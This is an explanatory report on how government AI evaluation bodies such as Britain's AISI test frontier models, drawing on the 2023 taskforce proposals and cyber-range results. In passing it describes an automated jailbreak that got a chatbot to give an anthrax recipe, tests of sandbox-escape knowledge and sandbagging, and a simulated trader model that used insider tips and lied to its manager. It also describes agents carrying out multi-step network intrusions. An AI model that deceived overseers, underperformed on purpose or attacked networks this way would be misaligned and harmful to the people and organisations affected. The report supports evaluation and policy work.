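# What a government AI evaluation body should prioritise: capability tests, safety cases or tracking the newest systems

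## What a government evaluation body can be asked to do

A government evaluation body is a state team that tests the most advanced AI models or reviews evidence about them. Only some of these bodies have legal powers. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States announced a counterpart the same month, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Commission set up the European AI Office in early 2024. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

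A government evaluation body can be asked to test models for dangerous abilities, to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release, or to keep measuring what the newest systems can do. People disagree about which it should do first. Because the three jobs overlap, officials often call them all "testing", but each is meant to answer a different question.

### Why governments test models

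A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means the same model can write an essay, answer a chemistry question and fix a computer program. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a frontier model in October 2026, and it will stop being one once enough better models are available.

Engineers choose a design for such a model and then train it, rather than programming each ability. Training adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts text well and, in later rounds, scores well on set tasks and human ratings. The ability to find a flaw in a web server may come as a by-product of training on code in general, without anyone having decided that the model should have it. Nobody can yet reliably tell from the weights whether a model has this ability, so the developer finds out by giving the finished model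 flawed software and watching what happens.

Companies already do this themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained why ministers also wanted testers outside the companies. Most evaluation of the leading models took place inside the firms that built them, nobody outside could verify the results, and developers had no common standard of quality. Some tests also need secret national security knowledge that only a state can supply. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, later said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

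Of these reasons, only the one about secret knowledge calls for a team inside government, and it applies mainly to weapons and network attacks, much less to problems such as bias in hiring software. An independent private auditor could deal with the complaint about unverified results.

### Three questions

If a minister wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network, the body can run a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. A capability is something a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a web server. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of AISI's first twelve months, describes several ways of testing for capabilities. Automated sets of hundreds of questions give a quick measure. Specialists work through threat scenarios with the model in more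 depth. In the slowest kind of study, which resembles a randomised trial, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task and researchers measure whether the model's help improved their performance.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. A model that fails a task on one bare prompt may succeed with a debugger and twenty attempts, so a low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried hard to raise it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* acknowledges that the institute's quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's ability in network attacks, so it also has security and AI experts work together to push the model further.

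Testing produces a report of the tasks, the conditions and the success rate. The developer can use it to decide what needs fixing before release, and security agencies can use it to prepare for attacks. It also informs a more formal decision if someone has set a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which further safeguards or a halt are required. One example is "The model can complete an expert-level network attack without human help." Ilott and Leung recount that at the Seoul summit of May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not exhibit certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, but left the specific levels for later. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee still counted the lack of risk thresholds among the weaknesses of the British system, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select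 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee heard that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

A capability score does not show how a model will respond to a request for help with a crime. That depends on the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A model might be able to explain embezzlement but refuse nearly every time. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this propensity by writing requests for criminal assistance, including one about embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors, and giving reworded versions to a range of models. A second AI model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI notes that the exercise covered only text, measured only compliance and allowed a single exchange per request. It therefore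 did not test what happens when someone rephrases a refused request and tries again.

Propensity matters for the next question, which is whether a model, with its safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from being misused or acting harmfully, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access, but they can fail. The Indian Express describes AISI staff asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but it eventually produced a recipe after the staff used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts.

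A developer can answer the question about safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A very simple safety case for a customer-service assistant might be that it cannot leak payment details because it has no connection to the payment database, with the system's access records as evidence. Safety cases for frontier models are far longer, and how to build them is a research problem. The evaluation body writes a review of the argument that identifies which claims the evidence supports and which it doesn't. The company or regulator responsible for the release decision can then use the review to decide whether to release the model, limit its availability or wait.

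An evaluation body can also be asked to track what the newest systems as a group can do and how fast that is changing. This work, called state-of-the-art assessment, produces a series of comparable measurements over time. The main British example is AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cites one of its findings, that success on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The department added that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations, but ministers, legislators and foreign governments can still use such figures to decide how soon to legislate or which defences to fund. In the United States, the work also serves to compare American systems with those of rivals. NIST's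 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. The centre's staff have assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### One model, three documents

A hypothetical case, with invented figures, shows how much the jobs differ. A developer has trained a model that can find flaws in software and has added filters that block requests to attack other people's systems. It plans to release the model in four weeks through a paid online service. Today it offers an evaluation body access to the model.

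If the body spends the month on a dangerous capability evaluation, its staff will ask the developer to turn the filters off so that they can measure the model's underlying ability. The staff hide 20 flaws in test programs, give the model a debugger and ten attempts at each flaw, and let specialists steer it when it gets stuck. The model finds 14 flaws and writes working attacks for five of them. If the agreed threshold is a working attack on any flaw that would take a professional a week to find, and one of the five qualifies, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer learns from this result that a great deal now depends on the filters, but the evaluation provides no evidence on whether they work.

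Suppose instead that the staff review a safety case. The developer's main claim is that the model, offered through this service with these filters, will not add appreciably to the harm that criminals do. The developer can't use an inability argument, which rests on the model being unable to cause the harm even without safeguards, because the model writes working attacks. The case has to rest on the filters, customer identity checks and monitoring of use. The reviewers turn the filters back on and attack them, and they also check the argument for gaps. They might find that the developer tested the filters only in English, or that the whole case assumes nobody will steal the weights. Their review sets out those objections and the conditions on which the conclusion depends. The review applies to the paid service. If the developer later published the weights for anyone to download, users could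 remove the filters, and the safety case would fail even though the model had not changed.

For a state-of-the-art assessment, the staff repeat the test they gave earlier models, with the same 20 flaws, one attempt at each and no specialist to help. The new model finds nine, compared with four for the best model of the previous year and two for the best of the year before. The staff add the result to a chart and send it to ministers and to the officials who defend public networks, who may conclude that organisations have less time than they used to for repairing known flaws. The chart would be nearly as useful two weeks after the release as two weeks before it, and the developer learns little from it about whether to release the model.

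All three exercises could use the same 20 flaws, but they need different settings, so one round of testing won't serve for all of them. A capability evaluation needs the strongest elicitation available and no filters, while a safety review needs the filters that customers will encounter. Tracking a trend requires the same conditions for every model, even after the testers have learned better methods. Otherwise, scores may rise because the testers improved. Staff can retest old models with the new methods if developers still offer those models and someone has the time. A small team with four weeks would probably have to choose between the exercises.

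### Testers, advisers and regulators

A body's role determines what it can do with any of these documents. A tester measures and reports. An adviser explains the measurements to someone in authority and suggests possible responses. A regulator has the legal power to demand access or documents, require changes, forbid a release or impose a penalty.

AISI began as a tester. Its founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. A year later Ilott and Leung repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates". The institute also advises the government. In 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He drew on conversations with the institute and with company leaders, and asked the institute to publish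 its letter briefing him on the risks (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). One person can work on both testing and advice. The government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute in 2026 and also named her security adviser to its AI Taskforce, a new strategy unit at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*).

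Britain has no regulator for frontier models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in September 2026 that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The missing powers affect some of the three jobs more than others. Anyone can measure a model that is already on sale, so much of state-of-the-art assessment needs no permission. Pre-deployment testing, which an outside body carries out before a model reaches the public, needs the developer's consent or a law. AISI has had to rely on consent, and in September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister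 says* reports that disclosure and the minister's later assurance that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon.

A safety case raises a further difficulty because calling a system "safe enough" involves judging how much risk the public should bear. Experiments can estimate the risk but can't determine how much is acceptable. The Commons committee would leave that decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament, with AISI supplying technical evidence and a separate regulator enforcing the result. Without such a regulator, a tester who finds a flaw in a developer's safety case can record it but can't require the developer to wait.

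### The three bodies

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's essential remit. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, and now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out how the prime minister distributed the department's functions among other departments. AISI has no statutory powers, although by late 2024 ministers had announced plans to give it a basis in statute.

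CAISSI started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By October 2026 it was called CAISSI, which matches the executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" that Dinner described in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). It is still part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

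The European Commission set up the European AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. It is the only one of the three bodies backed by a regulator's powers. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission, working through the Office, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce developers' duties from August 2026.

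## The 2023 proposals for Britain's first AI taskforce

The taskforce that became AISI still had no settled purpose in the summer of 2023. Ministers had announced it that April as the Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model), with an initial £100 million. Safety was only part of the plan. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* also described spending on computing infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months, to give Britain its own "sovereign" capabilities.

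The emphasis changed in June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus before an international summit that autumn, and reported that AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth then used Twitter to ask specialists how they could help. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", he wrote, in a thread that a forum user copied into *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Several people and organisations responded with their own programmes.

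### Measuring first

In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (July 2023), Jack Clark argued that the taskforce should concentrate on evaluating frontier models. He ranked its possible tasks from P0 (those without which it would achieve nothing useful) to P3 (those that would be nice to have). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce hoped to test. He wrote the essay while on paternity leave and warned that it might not match Anthropic's views.

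Clark gave top priority, or P0, to the ability to prompt any frontier model. He thought an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's own computers, would be enough for about 90 per cent of the work. The taskforce would run a model itself only when no API existed, for example after a leak of the weights. With this access it could check what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind claimed about their models and find out whether freely circulating models could be seriously misused. Government experts could also examine a new model before release. Clark imagined ministers telling a company that it could release a model only if those experts had first tested it for a particular misuse, though the taskforce had no power to impose that condition.

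P1 was the development of better tests for misuse and for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Clark preferred misuse tests where the state had an advantage, such as access to classified information. His example of an alignment test, which he said might turn out to be wrong, was to ask a model about the sealed-off environment it was running in and how it could break out, then look for signs that it was deliberately answering poorly. He thought the attempt would be worthwhile even if the tests disappointed. In hundreds of conversations he had found policymakers assuming that good tests for bias or biological risk already existed, and he thought a disciplined team could show them how far that was from the truth.

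Clark gave four tasks the rank of P2:

- Tests of a model's effects on society, such as bias. He called this work incredibly important but doubted that the taskforce had any advantage over universities, think tanks and companies already doing it.
- A science of evaluation, meaning the study of what makes a test reliable. This depended on P0 and P1, and outside scientists might do it better if the taskforce published its results.
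- A survey of the state of the field every six months. Clark feared this would become "potemkin policy work", which feels like policy analysis to the people doing it and changes little. He co-chaired one such survey, Stanford's AI Index, and Hogarth had worked on another.
- Ideas for regulation. A team that could measure a property would be better placed to propose rules about it, but proposing rules makes enemies in government, so the taskforce would need the prime minister's backing.

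Clark ranked grants to outside researchers last, at P3. He wrote that they are an easy way to feel useful and can waste a lot of money. He would have waited to make them until the taskforce's own work had shown where the gaps were.

The survey that Clark ranked low was to be a short written digest of events, such as a leaked model or a large commercial launch, so its rank doesn't mean that he thought little of state-of-the-art assessment. The P0 and P1 work would produce a series of test scores with almost no extra effort, provided the testers kept the conditions constant.

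By his list, the whole programme needed 15 to 20 staff, most of them engineers and researchers. He warned that without that technical staff, a taskforce either comes to believe whatever industry experts tell it or produces papers too general to use.

Clark put measurement ahead of regulation because he thought that without it governments "stand almost no chance" of understanding AI systems or holding their developers to account. This is plainly right for some rules. If a law forbids the release of any model that substantially helps a novice make a nerve agent, somebody has to be able to measure how much a model helps.

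Officials don't need such a test to require a company to disclose how much computing power it used and which tests it ran. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), published the same month by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, asked for legislation on foundation models as soon as possible, including mandatory reporting by their developers. Mulani and Whittlestone had already sketched a voluntary version in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Companies would send the government a "training run report" before, during and after training, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before deployment. They argued that early access to models was no substitute, because it would come only once a model was fully trained and because the companies could run tests that the government couldn't.

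They also noted that reporting could backfire, because a company that expects its findings to be used against it may decide to look less hard. To prevent this, they suggested assurances about how officials would use the information and possibly some protection from liability. The concern is stronger for a compulsory scheme.

Measuring first therefore makes some decisions possible, and it delays others only if ministers choose to wait for the results. Clark's plan makes waiting easy because he sets no date or level of knowledge at which the taskforce should move on to rules. His best defence is that reports are of little use to officials who can't check them. A ministry with a reporting law but no technical staff would collect documents that only the companies understood. This is a strong reason to hire testers early but a much weaker reason to delay the reporting law until they have finished,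 and Clark doesn't argue for that delay in his essay.

### Refusing to certify

Conjecture, a London AI company founded to work on safety, published *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* on 21 July 2023. The company wanted the taskforce to say publicly that current evaluations could not, on their own, certify a model as "safe". It argued that testers learn only about the abilities their prompts happen to bring out, and can't tell how many they have missed.

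Conjecture also objected to testing only finished models, because a developer forbidden to release a model still has it. Staff can use it inside the company or deploy it in another country, and thieves can steal it. Conjecture wanted tests on checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, and wanted training to continue only if the model passed. It proposed that the taskforce end the run if a model failed certain tests.

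It also proposed that the taskforce publish a monthly report on the companies' safety plans, on a website modelled on Britain's COVID-19 dashboard. In a questionnaire, the taskforce would ask each frontier company to estimate the risk that its AI would cause human extinction, say when it expected powerful autonomous systems to exist, and explain how it planned to develop and deploy its models safely. Answering would be voluntary. If a company didn't answer, the taskforce would leave a blank or fill in its experts' best guess.

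The questionnaire would have been cheap, and publishing a well-known company's unanswered questions might have embarrassed it into answering. Like a safety case, the questionnaire also asks why the developer believes it can proceed safely. But the answers would only have been assertions, and to check them the taskforce would have needed much of the technical staff that Clark was asking for.

Even if an evaluation body refuses to call anything safe, the government can act on its bad results without trusting its clean ones. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, at least under those conditions. Conjecture therefore went too far in writing that even positive findings indicate only "an absence of evidence".

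Conjecture proposed limits on computing power for models that had not failed a test. Developers would register large training runs in advance. Runs above a "Frontier Threshold", measured by the total computation used in training, would face close monitoring and regular audits. Runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be prohibited by default until somebody could produce credible plans for controlling and predicting the resulting system. The taskforce would have a legal power to request a halt.

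Conjecture gave ministers plenty to act on, provided Parliament passed the laws. The scheme's weakness is that it uses computing power as a proxy for danger. A fixed limit would stop a large, harmless model and allow a smaller, dangerous one. Conjecture accepted that the thresholds might need to fall as training methods became more efficient, and it would have relaxed the prohibition if given good evidence. Until then, developers would bear the consequences of not knowing whether a model was dangerous, which fall on the public when there is no prohibition. The refusal to certify is compatible with either arrangement, so it settles less than it seems to.

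### Advice that ministers must answer

Some time before the November summit, Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* proposed that the taskforce move gradually from testing to regulation. Apollo is an independent organisation that tests models for deception, especially the ability to appear aligned when they are not. It wanted the taskforce to begin as a hub for other evaluators, then fund research, issue technical guidance, inspect models and finally license companies if Britain adopted a licensing scheme.

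Apollo favoured grants much more than Clark did. It wanted the taskforce to offer academics, charities and companies open-ended research grants, as well as contracts for narrower questions such as how to test a model's hacking ability. Apollo might have received such money itself, but there was a case for grants whatever its motives, because few people knew how to run these tests in 2023 and the taskforce could not hire all of them. Clark's objection was about the order of work, and a small contract for a question the team had already identified would meet it.

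Apollo proposed backing the taskforce's guidance with a legal mandate. Ministers would have to explain how they planned to carry out the taskforce's technical recommendations or why they rejected them. Apollo modelled this on the Climate Change Act 2008, which requires the government to respond to its independent climate advisers.

This proposal dealt more directly than any other from 2023 with what happens after a worrying test. Testers wouldn't have to decide how much risk the public should bear, and ministers would have to respond to the result. It would also have been easier to legislate for than a ban on large training runs. But a minister could satisfy the duty to respond by giving a poor reason, and the developer could carry on regardless, because the duty binds only the government. Apollo presumably saw these limits, since inspections and licensing came next on its list.

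It also proposed that the taskforce concentrate on national security. Its position on the tests matched Clark's, but the powers it proposed went well beyond his. The taskforce would be able to stop the publication of strategically sensitive information, and would plan with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and SIS for incidents such as the illegal spread of a model.

### What the government adopted

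The government chose something close to Clark's programme. In its first progress report, in September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and defined its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Its partners included the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt.

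By the second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had reached 150 years of combined experience and 11 partners, including Apollo. Years of experience are a fair measure of recruitment, but not of whether the tests work. The report showed less progress on Clark's P0. Four months after the companies' promise, the taskforce was still working with them to secure access.

By then, Rishi Sunak had said in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". James Heale of *The Spectator* quoted him asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research into how AI works and the harm it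 does. Sunak had used Clark's argument for building a technical team to justify postponing laws, including laws that didn't depend on the team's results.

The law academic Albert Sanchez-Graells objected in *What's the rush* that funding and practical power were bypassing the existing regulators, who were short of resources and still had to issue guidance on AI.

In November the UK government said the new institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and exchange information. The founding document said that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test and laid down no conditions for deployment. In it, the government also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked, which was most of Conjecture's case against certificates. But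 the government adopted neither the powers that Conjecture had proposed alongside this caveat nor Apollo's duty to respond.

The department kept the taskforce's original job of finding uses for AI in public services. An international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took on the survey of the field, with the institute as its secretariat. This arrangement should have taken up little of the testers' time.

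The AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers, already more than Clark's entire proposed staff. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported more than 30 in the fourth progress report that spring. The tests covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute therefore gave effects on society a higher priority than Clark had, and an early result suggests that it could contribute in this area. In a test described in its account of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) asked a model for career advice for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93 per cent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 per cent if they were less so.

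The same document included an early example of tracking progress, in which the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. It also described a demonstration by Apollo in which a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal insider tip 70 per cent of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. The institute cautioned that this was a single simulated example and did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

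The institute couldn't test every model, so it chose which to examine based partly on the computing power used to train them and partly on how accessible they were likely to be. Conjecture had instead wanted to use computing power to decide which training runs to forbid. The institute described its role as "a secondary check".

Events up to October 2026 have borne out Clark's view that everything depends on access, as AISI found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. They have also borne out Conjecture's warning that tests without a power to stop anything have "no teeth". Clark hoped that measurement would lead to regulation. So far it has led to calls for a British regulator, but Britain does not yet have one.

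## Testing for dangerous capabilities: AISI's simulated network attack

Clark wanted government testers to concentrate on misuse where the state had an advantage, and AISI's work on network attacks is a mature example. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

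A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill, while an intruder in a company's network has to link dozens of actions across different machines. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks.

### From threat scenario to report

In AISI's threat scenario, an attacker already has a foothold in a small company's network and tells an AI agent to carry out the rest of the attack. The test therefore leaves out the first break-in. This is reasonable because an attacker can get a foothold without AI, for instance with a stolen password, but it means a pass covers only part of an attack.

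AISI turned this scenario into a 32-step task in which the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to explore the network, obtain login details, move from machine to machine and work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. AISI estimates that the task would take a person 20 hours. The designers planted a route to the data, so a model that finishes has found a path they knew existed.

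The staff then try to draw out what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes a simple loop in which the model issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The model uses a standard collection of security-testing tools, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. As the run goes on, software condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can keep working.

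AISI scores a model by counting how many of the 32 steps it completes, and groups the steps into nine milestones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished the range, so a pass/fail score would have rated it the same as a model that couldn't start. The steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 hasn't necessarily done half the work.

AISI reported the number of runs, the token budget and the features the range lacked. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

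A long chain of steps can also make a small difference in reliability between models look large when the main result reported is the number of completed attacks. If a model gets one try at each step and has a 95 per cent chance of success every time, it will finish all 32 steps in about 19 per cent of runs (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99 per cent, it will finish in about 72 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

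### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the model, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete over a very long series under the same conditions. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent could easily complete three attempts in one set of ten and six in the next. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, and the intervals here are wide.

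| Model | Range | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions were equally able and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. Similarly, the identical scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview do not prove that the two are equally able.

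AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, and the newer version did so three times. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure does not show that it was weak at attacking industrial systems. AISI warned against this kind of inference.

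AISI could settle the question with more attempts. Testers need about 42 attempts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. A run by a later OpenAI model on a harder range typically cost $168, and at that price 42 attempts would cost about $7,000. Mythos Preview may cost more, but money is probably less of an obstacle for a government body than time with the model.

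Small samples matter most when a model fails. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A model with true success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.26. An attacker who can make ten attempts against ten companies would accept a much lower success rate.

These intervals also cover only one source of error, the variation between attempts at the same network. Making more than ten attempts at The Last Ones would not show how a model would perform on a network built differently.

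### A harder network

AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. On 1 December it published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on network defence, helped to review its security. This time the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

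OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Chance can't plausibly explain this contrast, though it could explain the difference between the two Mythos scores. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a split this complete in GPT-6.2 Astra's favour would occur about once in 455 times if the two models were equally able.

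The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in several headlines was the time of the fastest run.

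A mistake in the set-up made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break into the network from outside. AISI plans to fix the mistake and run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

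Other features of the range favoured the attacker. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. These last differences may have made the attack easier or harder, since a real company's old machines and forgotten accounts can give an attacker openings that a tidy simulation lacks.

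### Why start with these tests

The case for putting capability tests first is that other officials can act on the results at once. The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside AISI's results. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, disconnect services that don't need the internet and take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the agency considers cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier out of date.

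None of this required power over OpenAI. A body without legal powers, such as AISI, can still reduce harm by testing, because a hospital can repair its network whether or not a regulator can delay a model. The specific result that the model took control of this network in 12 runs out of 12 is also more useful to a minister or a network manager than a general warning that AI is becoming dangerous. AISI can also give the next model the same task.

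Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC could have told companies to update their software without spending five months on a simulated network. But many organisations have had that advice for years and not followed it, and evidence of a new threat may persuade a finance director when a checklist has not. The government could measure whether it does by checking how quickly organisations repair known flaws after a warning.

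Public versions of the Astra models, with safeguards, were already in use when AISI published, so its warning was "early" only relative to when attackers can use this ability without safeguards. One way this could happen is through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for Astra, defenders have four to seven months from the model's release.

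### From ability to harm

A capability shown in a test leads to a real attack only if someone who wants to cause harm gets hold of the model, overcomes or avoids its safeguards, uses it competently, and reaches a target that doesn't stop the attack in time. AISI's ranges measure what happens if most of those conditions are met, because staff turned the safeguards off and supplied the access and the objective. This is the right design for measuring ability, but the NCSC can learn little from it about how many attacks to expect.

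Haigh cautioned that the results didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommended that tests include active defenders. AISI had promised in April to develop ranges with monitoring and live incident response, but Zero Energy delivered only the automated part. Nobody can say how much a response team would reduce Astra's success until AISI runs the same model against a network with and without one.

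Real incidents so far look different from the behaviour in Zero Energy. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. If this pattern continues, the time and cost of a run may indicate near-term harm better than whether a model can invent a new technique. GPT-6.2 Astra's fall in median cost from $429 to $168 would then deserve as much attention as its perfect score.

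The human user also limits what a model makes possible, particularly in biology, where somebody has to carry out the model's instructions in a laboratory. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet only. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

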